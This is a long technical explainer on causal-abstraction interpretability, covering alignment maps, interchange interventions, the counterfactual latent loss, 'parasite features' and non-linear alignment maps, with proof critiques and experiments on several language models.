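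Such a change can also have no visible effect until the context changes. The researchers extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score is $n_3 + q - 1$, where $q$ is a number that comes from the context. On natural activations, C wins only if $q$ is above 1.25, but after the intervention it wins whenever $q$ is above 0.75. The intervention therefore looks perfect if every test pair has a $q$ below 0.75.

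Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim the intervention is meant to support. In the small linear network, the illusory swap gave (3, 2, 1), while the natural activation for the input 5 is (5, 0, 5). The difference, (−2, 2, −4), is in the null space of the output weights, so the swap is harmless by that standard. In a network with a linear output, the same is true of *every* altered activation that gives the right answer. The standard is adequate for claims about the total effect on the output, but it can't identify which direction carries the signal.

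### The counterfactual latent loss

One remedy is to penalise divergence during training. The counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced for Model Alignment Search, compares the altered activation with natural ones that already have the intended variable values. Take the equality task, with a base whose first pair is unequal and whose second pair is equal. If the intervention sets $V_1$ to True, the target is the average activation over inputs in which both pairs are equal. With this average as $h_{CL}$, the loss is

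$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h' - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\langle h',\, h_{CL}\rangle}{\|h'\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}$$

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, where $\epsilon$ weights the penalty.

Grant and colleagues added this loss to Boundless DAS on the price task. Because prices are continuous, the original data seldom contained an example with the required values, so they generated matching prompts. For small values of $\epsilon$, EMD fell while IIA stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly. This suggests that at least part of the divergence in the original experiment was unnecessary, since other maps did equally well and stayed closer to natural activations.

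The average is a questionable target, though, if a class consists of separate clusters. In the four-neuron example, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that point, all three neurons in the next layer are 0, so the network outputs "B". The loss would therefore pull the altered activation towards a divergent point that gives the wrong answer.

A second version compares only the parts of the two activations that lie in the subspace for the causal variable. It can be used to train a map without the DAS loss, so that training never uses the network's output. A high IIA is then better evidence than usual, because the map was not optimized for it.

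The researchers tried this version on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and sixteen of noise. The meaningful dimensions form a grid of ten classes, and a small network learned to tell the classes apart. On classes held out from the map's training, the results were:

| Training loss | EMD in the two meaningful dimensions | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
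| CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

Divergence fell by almost four-fifths, but IIA was already near its maximum. For a harder test, the researchers formed a tightly spaced group of four classes and a widely spaced group of four, trained a network and a map on one group, and tested the map on the other. Maps trained with the CL loss had higher IIA on the held-out group than maps trained with the DAS loss.

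Across 30 training runs, higher EMD during training correlated with lower IIA outside the training distribution (slope −0.34, $R^2$ = 0.73). At that slope, the EMD difference in the table would correspond to a difference of about 0.9 percentage points in IIA. The runs mix three training losses, so the choice of loss could affect both EMD and IIA without divergence causing the lower IIA. The result is encouraging, but in this setting the researchers knew the meaningful dimensions in advance and could label every activation.

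### Which maps these experiments used

| Experiment | Map |
|---|---|
| Name position and factual recall, Makelov and colleagues | Orthogonal |
| Approximation of ROME, Makelov and colleagues | One direction of any length, set to zero |
| Name position, Wu and colleagues | Orthogonal |
| Mean differences and sparse autoencoders | No alignment map |
| Price task, with and without the CL loss | Orthogonal |
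| Ten artificial classes, with both losses | Probably linear |

The last entry is uncertain because *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls the map a rotation matrix in the main text, while its appendix describes the invertible matrix from the counting experiments. The appendix gives the full construction, so it is more likely to be right. That construction excludes almost all orthogonal maps, so the artificial task can't be used to test orthogonal maps either.

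None of these experiments trains both an orthogonal and a linear map on the same network and compares how far each moves activations from natural ones, so we have no measurement of how much oblique projections increase or reduce this divergence.

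## Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A competent language model uses a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". It has no reason to choose the verb by gender. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues nevertheless trained alignment maps for a rule that does so. Swapping one coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. The researchers attribute this to the alignment map joining two directions in the model, one that separates the sentences by gender and another that changes the number of the verb. They call the result a parasite feature.

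### Discriminative and steering directions

A causal variable's input side is the rule that computes its value, and its output side is the rule that turns that value into an output. Let $f(x)$, which is either 0 or 1, be the variable's value for input $x$, and let $g(x, v)$ be the high-level model's output when the variable is set to $v$. Sutter and colleagues define one kind of direction for each side.

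A unit vector $\psi_D$ is a discriminative direction if there is a threshold $\delta_D > 0$ such that every natural activation satisfies

$$\langle \psi_D, h\rangle > \delta_D \;\text{ if } f(x) = 1, \qquad \langle \psi_D, h\rangle < -\delta_D \;\text{ if } f(x) = 0$$

A unit vector $\psi_S$ is a steering direction if there is a threshold $\delta_S > 0$ such that the network outputs $g(x, 1)$ whenever $\langle \psi_S, h\rangle > \delta_S$ and $g(x, 0)$ whenever $\langle \psi_S, h\rangle < -\delta_S$. A discriminative direction separates the inputs but may not affect the output, and the reverse is true of a steering direction.

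An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses the activation's value along $\psi_D$ to change its value along $\psi_S$, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't formally define causal independence, but they consider either of two conditions sufficient: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and number, or moving along $\psi_D$ doesn't shift the boundary at which $\psi_S$ changes the output. The interpretability illusion of Makelov and colleagues is the special case in which $\psi_D$ doesn't affect the output and natural activations don't vary along $\psi_S$.

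Suppose a language model produces singular or plural verbs to match the subject, and we add one neuron to a layer. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing weights, so adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input. An alignment map can still use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls verb number. Swapping values along that direction between inputs makes gender appear to influence the verb, even though the new neuron has no effect on the output.

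Whether such a swap actually changes the verb depends on the distances involved. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 or +1 depending on the class of the input, the second is 0 for every natural input, and the output changes when the second exceeds 3. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). A linear map can read along $r$ = (1, 0) and write along $w$ = (1, 2), whose inner product is 1 as required. The reading of the difference is 2, so

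$$h' = (-1,\, 0) + 2\,(1,\, 2) = (1,\, 4)$$

The second coordinate moves by 4 and the output changes. An orthogonal map can move that coordinate by at most 1, which is half the distance between base and source, so the output stays the same.

This limit is weak because it depends on the scale of the inert neuron. That scale is arbitrary, since nothing downstream uses the neuron's output. If its values were −4 and +4, an orthogonal map at 45 degrees would move the base from (−4, 0) to (0, 4), which is past the threshold.

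### The theorem for linear maps

The first theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always make this connection. It needs a discriminative direction and a steering direction that aren't parallel, and three quantities measured on natural activations:

- $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between a reading along $\psi_S$ and the nearer of the thresholds $\pm\delta_S$.
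- $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest absolute reading along $\psi_S$.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_D$ between two inputs of the same class.

The condition is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D}$$

If it holds, the theorem claims that some invertible linear map makes every interchange intervention agree with the high-level model.

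The proof constructs the map. With $\rho = \langle \psi_D, \psi_S\rangle$, it reads along $\psi_D$ and writes along

$$w = (1 - \lambda\rho)\,\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S$$

for a number $\lambda$ still to be chosen. The inner product of $\psi_D$ and $w$ is 1 for every $\lambda$. One unit of difference in the reading moves the base along $\psi_S$ by $c = \rho + \lambda(1 - \rho^2)$, and $\lambda$ can give $c$ any value.

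If source and base belong to different classes, their readings differ by more than $2\delta_D$, so the base moves by more than $2\delta_D c$. A move of $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S$ is enough to reach the right output region from any natural starting point. If they belong to the same class, the base moves by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,c$, which should stay below $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ so that the base crosses no threshold. Both requirements hold if

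$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D} < c < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

and the condition of the theorem says that this interval isn't empty.

In the example above, let the size of the first coordinate vary between 1 and 1.5 within each class. Then $\delta_D$ is about 1, $\delta_S$ is 3, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is 0, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is 3 and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is 0.5. Any $c$ between 1.5 and 6 works, and the write direction (1, 2) has $c = 2$. The two directions must not be parallel, but the condition doesn't otherwise restrict the angle between them or require them to be connected in the network.

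### A missing assumption

The proof has a gap where it handles inputs of the same class. It shows that the intervention doesn't change the network's output, then assumes that this output is the one the high-level model predicts. That is correct only if the network already agrees with the high-level model without an intervention.

The three conditions don't guarantee this agreement. Suppose the network in the example outputs True when the second coordinate is above 3 and False otherwise. It then outputs False on every natural input, while the high-level model outputs True on half of them. All three conditions hold, but no alignment map, linear or nonlinear, can make the two agree. When the source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary output, which differs from the high-level model's on half of the inputs.

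The definition of a steering direction also does not specify what the network does between the thresholds, so moving an activation within that range could still change the output. Requiring all natural activations to lie beyond the thresholds might avoid this, but it would make the theorem nearly trivial. If the network agrees with the high-level model, inputs with $f(x) = 1$ must lie above $\delta_S$ and the others below $-\delta_S$. The steering direction then separates the classes by itself, and an orthogonal map that swaps along $\psi_S$ alone would be perfect.

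The theorem becomes true if we also assume that the network gives the high-level model's answer on unaltered inputs and that small moves between the thresholds don't change that answer. The warning still applies, because a network can easily satisfy both assumptions without computing the variable. But the theorem doesn't cover the rule about gender and verbs, since the models in question don't follow that rule on ordinary sentences.

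### The theorem for orthogonal maps

The second theorem makes the same claim for orthogonal maps under stricter conditions:

$$\delta_D > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_S, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}} + \varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}} < 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

where $\varepsilon^{S}_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference along $\psi_S$ within a class. An orthogonal map can't amplify the difference between source and base, so the classes themselves have to be far enough apart. The example with inputs at ±1 and a threshold of 3 fails the first condition, and the version with inputs at ±4 passes it.

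The proof swaps along the normalised difference $\psi_D - \psi_S$, which sends the base the wrong way. Let $d_b$ and $d_s$ be the readings of base and source along $\psi_D$, and $t_b$ and $t_s$ their readings along $\psi_S$. After the swap, the reading along $\psi_S$ is

$$t' = -\tfrac{1}{2}(d_s - d_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t_s + t_b)$$

If the base has the value 0 and the source has the value 1, then $d_s - d_b > 2\delta_D$, and $t'$ ends up below $-\delta_S$. In that region the network outputs $g(x, 0)$, but the high-level model predicts $g(x, 1)$. In the proof, this case counts as a success because the base crosses a threshold, although it crosses the wrong one.

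Using the sum $\psi_D + \psi_S$ corrects the error. The sign of the first term changes, and

$$t' = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_s - d_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(t_s + t_b) > \delta_D - \varepsilon_{\text{max}} > \delta_S$$

With inputs at ±4, the sum moves the base from (−4, 0) to (0, 4), and the difference moves it to (0, −4). The bound for inputs of the same class is the same for both, so the theorem holds under its stated conditions plus the two assumptions missing from the linear case. An orthogonal search can therefore still find parasite features, but only if the classes differ by more than twice the steering threshold along a discriminative direction.

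### Gender and verb number in three models

Sutter and colleagues compared orthogonal maps with their wider rotation+linear class, which consists of a rotation followed by a 2×2 matrix. They swapped a single coordinate with both kinds of map. For single-coordinate swaps, the rotation+linear class is as flexible as the full set of invertible matrices.

The sentences had singular subjects, as in "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The high-level model continues the first with "is" and the second with "are". The researchers trained the maps at the last token of the subject, with 400 training pairs and 50 held-out pairs. The training also included same-gender pairs, for which the target was no change in the odds. The high-level model would instead use a plural verb after any feminine subject, but no map could have achieved that. So the experiment tests whether a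 *change* of gender changes the verb.

The score, taken from the benchmark *CausalGym*, is the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention raises the odds of the intended verb form against the other. A score of 0 means no effect, and 2.5 means that the odds rise about twelvefold.

In Pythia-1B, the wider class scored clearly higher than orthogonal maps, with its best result in layer 4. Orthogonal maps also had some effect. Here are selected layers from the two other models:

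| Model and layer | Orthogonal | Rotation and 2×2 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium, layer 1 (best for both) | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| GPT2-medium, layer 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, layer 4 (best for orthogonal) | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, layer 11 (best for the wider class) | 1.51 | 2.83 |

The wider class scores higher than the orthogonal class in 26 of 28 layers of Qwen2-1.5B, but it has no advantage in GPT2-medium. From layer 13 to layer 18 of GPT2-medium, it scores less than half as much as the orthogonal class, although Sutter and colleagues call the two roughly equal in that model. Because the wider class includes every orthogonal map, its best map can't score lower than the best orthogonal one. Gradient descent must have failed to find better maps in those layers, so the scores in this table are only lower bounds on the best score each class can reach.

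In GPT2-medium, even an orthogonal map raised the odds of the intended verb about twelvefold for a variable the model almost certainly doesn't have. The researchers suggest that orthogonal maps may be finding parasites in this model, or that parasites may emerge with scale, and they leave the question open.

A large score doesn't necessarily mean that the preferred verb changes. If "is" starts out a hundred times as likely as "are", raising the odds of "are" seventeenfold, as in layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B, still leaves "is" about six times as likely. These results show a strong influence on the verb but can't be converted into an IIA.

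The models regularly use the steering direction in this task, since sentences with plural subjects such as "the keys" require it. An altered activation can therefore be typical of plural subjects but wrong for the sentence being processed. A divergence measure that compares altered activations with activations from all kinds of English sentences could miss this error.

### The carry in two-digit addition

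The carry in addition, which appears in *MIB*, is a plausible causal variable, unlike gender in a model of verb number. The high-level model adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

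The orthogonal maps in the benchmark used 16 coordinates for the carry and had an IIA in Llama-3.1-8B of 54% on average over layers and 65% in the best layer. In Gemma-2 the figures were 31% and 35%, which the benchmark's creators consider chance level. They attribute the difference to tokenization, since Llama represents a two-digit number as one token and Gemma uses one token for each digit.

Even the 65% probably overstates how well the map finds the carry. Half of the benchmark's test pairs are random, and the other half keep the tens digits and change only the carry. For example, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, the intervention should change the answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the source's own answer. In all pairs of this kind, the source's answer has the same tens digit as the correct output, so a map that copies this digit passes without finding a carry. This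 shortcut doesn't work on random pairs, and there the benchmark's creators report a total failure. A later variant of DAS, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, passes the coordinates through a tanh function during training. It didn't help either, scoring 53% on average and again 65% in the best layer.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the search in Llama-3.1-8B with both classes of map. They trained the maps on 34,400 pairs, using the last token of the input and only problems that the model solves correctly. One-coordinate orthogonal maps again failed to align the carry, but adding the 2×2 matrix gave high accuracy on held-out pairs across layers, with the highest in layer 20.

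By the usual standard, this would count as finding the carry, encoded in a direction that isn't orthogonal to those of other variables. Sutter and colleagues accept that the gap between the two classes can't settle the question. The meaning of the directions can't settle it either, because a carry does affect the tens digit, whereas gender doesn't affect verb number. The case for a parasite depends on three further tests.

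### Moving activations around the plane

The 2×2 matrix mixes only two coordinates, so a two-dimensional plot can show everything the map uses. For each point on the plot, the researchers picked a random test prompt, set its two coordinates to that point's values, and recorded how the output changed.

The plots for gender and for the carry have the same structure. The natural inputs form two separate clusters on one diagonal, in a region where the output doesn't change. The regions where it does change lie towards the ends of the other diagonal. For addition, the answer rises by 10 in one of these regions and falls by 10 in the other.

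This arrangement explains how the one-coordinate swap works. Suppose problems without a carry lie at (−2, 2) and problems with a carry lie at (2, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of a base problem without a carry with that of a problem with a carry moves the base to (2, 2). No natural input lies there, and the answer is 10 higher. The reverse swap moves a base problem with a carry to (−2, −2), where the answer is 10 lower.

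Swapping *both* coordinates moves the base to the source's position in the plane and leaves the output unchanged. So the natural difference between the two kinds of problem in this plane doesn't change the answer, which changes only when the coordinates are combined in a way that no input produces. This suggests a simple test that needs no plot, because swapping both coordinates is an ordinary orthogonal intervention on the plane. If the effect disappears when the whole plane comes from the source, the one-coordinate result is probably an artifact of joining unrelated directions.

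The prompts in the addition plot were random, so nearly half of those in the "+10" region should already have had a carry. A real carry is either 0 or 1, so it can't add a second ten. If the region is as uniform as the researchers describe it, the map provides a way to add ten to any answer, whether or not there was already a carry.

For comparison, the same class of map was trained on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, where singular and plural subjects need different verb forms. The best score was 4.3, at layer 2, which means the odds rose more than seventyfold. In this plot, the natural inputs lie inside the output regions of their own classes. This is only one faithful example, but it shows that the method doesn't always produce the parasitic pattern.

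Sutter and colleagues emphasise the right angle between the discriminative and steering directions in the plots. This is the weaker part of the evidence, because the angle depends on the scale of the coordinates, which has no effect on interventions. Halving the second coordinate leaves every one-coordinate swap the same but shrinks the angle between the two diagonals from 90 to 53 degrees. The researchers' own definition of a parasite doesn't require its two directions to be perpendicular either. A better criterion is whether the natural inputs lie in the output regions of their own classes, because that doesn't depend on scale.

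It can still produce both false positives and false negatives. If every masculine subject in the data were singular and every feminine subject plural, the inputs would lie in the "right" output regions even if the model ignored gender. A real variable can also look parasitic if the network stores several copies of it. Changing one copy to the other class's value might have no visible effect, because the remaining copies outweigh it.

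### Removing the plane

If Llama uses the two directions to add numbers, deleting them should cause errors. Sutter and colleagues projected the activation in layer 20 onto the space perpendicular to the plane and let the model continue:

| Intervention in layer 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Remove a random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

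The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, but tiny for a variable that should matter in nearly half of all two-digit sums. So changing the plane is enough to change the answer, but the network can compute the answer without it.

However, a small drop can have other causes. Later layers of a language model sometimes compensate for a missing component, a behaviour called self-repair, which Sutter and colleagues mention as a reason for caution. The model may also keep another copy of the carry outside the plane or at another position in the text. A stronger test would remove the plane in several consecutive layers, or measure how much information about the carry remains after the removal.

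A large drop in performance wouldn't have proved that the variable was real, either, because the model can use both of the joined directions for other purposes. For example, removing the direction for verb number from a language model should damage its grammar, whether or not an alignment map has connected that direction to gender.

The test also lacks a positive control. The number-agreement map would have been a natural one, since the model needs that variable. If removing its plane had caused many errors, the small drop for addition would be more convincing. The test can't be run for the rule about gender and verbs, because there is no normal performance on that rule to damage.

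### Variables that nobody believes in

The most persuasive test runs the same search for a variable that can't be real. In layer 20, Sutter and colleagues kept the distinction between problems with and without a carry but changed its effect, so that replacing a 0 with a 1 should raise the answer by $n$ instead of 10, and replacing a 1 with a 0 should lower it by $n$. They trained a separate map for each $n$ from 1 to 9, and all nine were at least 96.6% accurate.

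These strange rules belong to a proper high-level model. If $C(x)$ is the true carry and $v$ is the variable, the model's output is

$$\text{correct sum} + n\,\big(v - C(x)\big)$$

Without an intervention, $v$ equals $C(x)$ and the second term is zero, so this model solves every addition problem for every $n$. It therefore agrees with Llama on unaltered inputs, as the repaired theorem requires. With $n = 10$, it makes the same predictions as the carry model. If we judge by accuracy under intervention, Llama counts as implementing ten different algorithms, nine of which are absurd.

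A second invented variable concerns sentiment. The prompts had the form "The X was Y and Z. Overall, the sentiment is", where X was a kind of entertainment or food, and Y and Z were adjectives, either both positive or both negative. The researchers trained a map at the end of the first sentence to make entertainment lead to "positive" and food to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On 400 held-out pairs with new vocabulary, swapping between the categories in layer 22 gave a score of 3.6, which makes the intended word about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

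Swaps within a category should have left the output unchanged, but they changed the log-odds by 1.5 on average, a factor of more than four in the odds. The training is partly responsible, because for these pairs it rewarded raising the odds of the category's assigned word rather than keeping the output the same. So the map has learned something cruder than a clean two-valued variable, despite its high headline score.

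Control variables of this kind measure how much a class of maps can fit. When nine absurd rules pass, a high score for the tenth is almost no evidence about the network, though the tenth could still be true. A model with a real carry might also contain directions that add 1, 2 or 3 to its answers, and a flexible map could connect the carry to those as well. Deciding whether a particular fit is parasitic still requires testing what the map does, for example by swapping the whole plane.

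A failed control can give false reassurance, because the invented variable may have lacked a suitable steering direction, or gradient descent may have missed a map that exists, as it did in GPT2-medium. A useful control should therefore resemble the real hypothesis as closely as possible. The rules for $n$ from 1 to 9 do this well because they share the carry's inputs, layer, training data and discriminative distinction, and differ from it only in the size of the effect.

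### Parasites and variables that exist

Finding a parasite doesn't show that the network lacks the variable. Llama gets over 99% of these sums right, so it must somehow use the ones digits to produce the tens digit. It could do so without a separate carry, or represent the carry non-linearly, as *MIB* and Sutter and colleagues both suggest. The carry could also be represented linearly at another position in the text.

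A faithful map and a parasitic one can exist in the same layer. The DAS loss does not favor either, and the starting point of the search may determine which one it finds. A researcher who discovers that a map is parasitic should repeat the search from other starting points before giving up on the variable.

The same doubt applies to the counting networks in which only a linear map recovered Count. That map may have joined a trace of the count to an unrelated direction that controls when the network stops. This would be easy to test for the one-coordinate maps that Grant, Goodman and McClelland also trained, by swapping in the source's values for the whole plane spanned by the read and write directions. If the number of responses still changes, the parasitic explanation becomes much less likely.

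## Non-linear maps and the limits of expressiveness

A rotation followed by a 2×2 matrix was enough to fit nine absurd rules for addition. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result for alignment maps that can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some such map makes the network pass every interchange intervention.

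### The theorem

The assumptions are:

1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs have different activations in every layer (the network is injective).
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
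5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map explicitly, and a simplified version for one variable in one layer shows how it works. Call the activation for input number $n$ $h_n$, and let the alignment map write that number into every new coordinate:

$$\phi(h_n) = (n,\, n,\, \dots,\, n)$$

We assign the first coordinate to the causal variable. Replacing its value in base $n$ with its value in source $m$ gives $(m, n, \dots, n)$. If $m$ and $n$ differ, no input produces this combination, so we can still choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ sends it to. The combination identifies both inputs, and so determines what the high-level model would output for this pair. We then pick an unused activation at which the network gives that output. Assumption 3 guarantees that one exists, and since small changes to it don't change the output, there are enough such activations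 to give each pair its own.

The resulting map is a lookup table with one entry for each pair of inputs. It doesn't depend on how the network solves the task, and the same construction works for any other algorithm. A matrix can't store such a table, because it shifts the base activation by the same amount whenever the source and base activations differ by the same vector.

The fifth assumption is the one missing from the theorem on linear maps in *Parasite Features*. In the simplified version, it matters only when the source and base are the same input, which is rare in random test pairs. A network that can't do the task at all can therefore still have an IIA of 1.

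### Whether real networks meet the assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights are injective with probability 1, even though injectivity looks like the most doubtful assumption because functions such as ReLU can give two inputs the same activation. Two given inputs have the same activation only if at least one weight takes an exact value determined by the others, which has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. With countably many pairs of inputs, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero.

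This proof covers the activations of a whole layer, at all text positions together, in untrained transformers. The researchers only conjecture that the result also holds at a single position, where most alignment searches take place. Sutter and colleagues' *Parasite Features* treats injectivity as a general property of transformers and also cites Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) for it.

In the trained equality network, no two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same activations. But the network pushes some inputs very close together. Before the first layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same values of $V_1$ and $V_2$ is 0.085 apart, and the closest pair with different values is 0.16 apart. In the third layer, these distances are 0.0003 and 0.015. The third layer still encodes the identity of the objects, but on a much smaller scale than the equalities.

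Computers also store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token texts. One coordinate can't identify them all, so the construction wouldn't work exactly as described on a real machine. A block of several hundred coordinates could identify them, though. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find the map or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

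### From neurons to reversible networks

Sutter and colleagues then trained three kinds of map. The simplest swaps individual neurons, which a greedy search adds one at a time. The second, which they call linear, is an orthogonal matrix. The third is a reversible network. Each of its layers splits the vector into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and computes

$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small trained networks. To undo the step, one subtracts $G(a')$ from $b'$ to get $b$, and then $F(b)$ from $a'$ to get $a$. Since this never requires inverting $F$ or $G$, they can be any functions.

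The general invertible matrix falls between the second and third kinds, but the researchers didn't test it. A large enough reversible network can produce every intervention that an invertible matrix can. If $F$ and $G$ are linear, each step is a shear, and composing these shears can give every matrix with determinant 1. Any other invertible matrix differs from one of these only by an overall scale and perhaps the sign of a coordinate, neither of which affects interventions. So when the reversible network scores higher than the orthogonal matrix, the gain could come from oblique projections, non-linearity or both.

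On the hierarchical equality task, the orthogonal maps again did much worse in the third layer than in the first. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was close to 1 in all three layers. The orthogonal search seems to show where the network computes the two equalities, but that pattern disappears with the stronger map.

An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests how this can happen. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores the first equality and the final answer, but not the second equality. Suppose a layer does this with the values −1 and +1, and the rest of the network uses only the answer $Y$. The second equality is then the product $V_1 Y$. Replacing $V_1$ while keeping the second equality fixed should have these effects:

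| Base $(V_1, Y)$ | Source $(V_1, Y)$ | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) |
| (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) |

In both rows, source minus base is (−2, 0). An intervention with a matrix therefore moves both bases by the same amount, but $Y$ has to fall in the first row and rise in the second, so no invertible matrix can get both rows right. The non-linear map $\phi(V_1, Y) = (V_1,\, V_1 Y)$, which is invertible as long as $V_1$ isn't zero, gets every case right. It passes the test in a layer where $V_1$ no longer affects the output, so near-perfect IIA in the third layer of the real network doesn't show that the network still uses the equalities there.

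For the "identity of $x_1$" model, all three kinds of map stayed at about 0.5, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. On its own training data, the reversible network reached 0.99 with only 1,000 examples but didn't exceed 0.55 with the full 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the network was too small to fit the full set, and the tiny distances between activations support this. A non-linear search of limited size can therefore still reject some algorithms, but which ones depends partly on the map's size and the amount of data.

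Even in networks with random weights, the most complex reversible map reached an IIA above 0.80 for the two equalities. As the networks trained, simpler maps reached similar IIA.

### A test with a known answer

In these experiments, nobody knows for certain which algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, on a task with three pairs of vectors. With $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ for whether the vectors in each pair are equal, two algorithms give the same answer on every input:

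$$(e_1 \wedge e_2) \vee (e_2 \wedge e_3) \;=\; e_2 \wedge (e_1 \vee e_3)$$

The first algorithm, And-Or-And, has the two conjunctions as its variables. The second, And-Or, has $e_2$ and $(e_1 \vee e_3)$. The researchers trained one network to carry the variables of And-Or-And in fixed neurons of its second layer, and another to carry those of And-Or in the same way. They then froze both networks and searched the second layer of each for both algorithms. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

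| Network trained to use | Algorithm searched for | Orthogonal | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 1 | about 1 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 0.75 | almost as high as for And-Or-And |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 1 | about 1 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 0.65 | about 1 |

In both networks, the orthogonal maps identify the right algorithm, while the reversible maps fit both algorithms. To fit the wrong algorithm, a map must use information that the right algorithm doesn't need. In the network trained on And-Or-And, for example, both conjunctions are false for a base where only $e_2$ is true and for a base where only $e_1$ is true. Under the wrong algorithm, setting $(e_1 \vee e_3)$ to true should give True for the first base and False for the second. If the layer held only the two conjunctions, the bases would be indistinguishable and no map could get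 both outputs right. The layer must therefore retain some information about the individual equalities, which the reversible map uses.

The set-up favours orthogonal maps because training placed the two variables in separate neurons, and so at right angles. The same networks would still be a good test for invertible matrices, because the right algorithm is known. If an invertible matrix also fitted the wrong algorithm, that would be direct evidence that linear maps are too flexible.

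### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object task. The causal variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The maps swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but the reversible maps could fit the algorithm to all four. With random weights, IIA was 1 at every size. For the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training.

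In the 410-million-parameter model, the model's own accuracy began to rise at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map had nearly perfect IIA from the random initial weights onwards. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and mostly ignoring context. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The orthogonal map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 1 only at the end.

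This pattern makes the orthogonal map look like the more trustworthy measure. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that the orthogonal map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

The perfect scores on random weights depend on the same names appearing in the training and test sets, although no sentence appeared in both. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. A random network has no general way of copying a name to the output, so the map probably has to memorise an activation for each name, and it has none for a new one.

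A failed non-linear search is also hard to interpret. In one of five other training runs, the model learned the task, but the researchers then found no alignment, even with a reversible map. They think the map's training was at fault. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no map existed.

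### Variables that no matrix can swap

Some networks store variables in a way that no matrix can separate, so the simplest rule, banning non-linear maps, would miss those variables. Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues describe the resulting state as a sum of vectors, where each vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations.

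Suppose that there are two symbols, A and B, with a direction for each, and that the second position has a tenth of the magnitude of the first:

| Sequence | Along A's direction | Along B's direction |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
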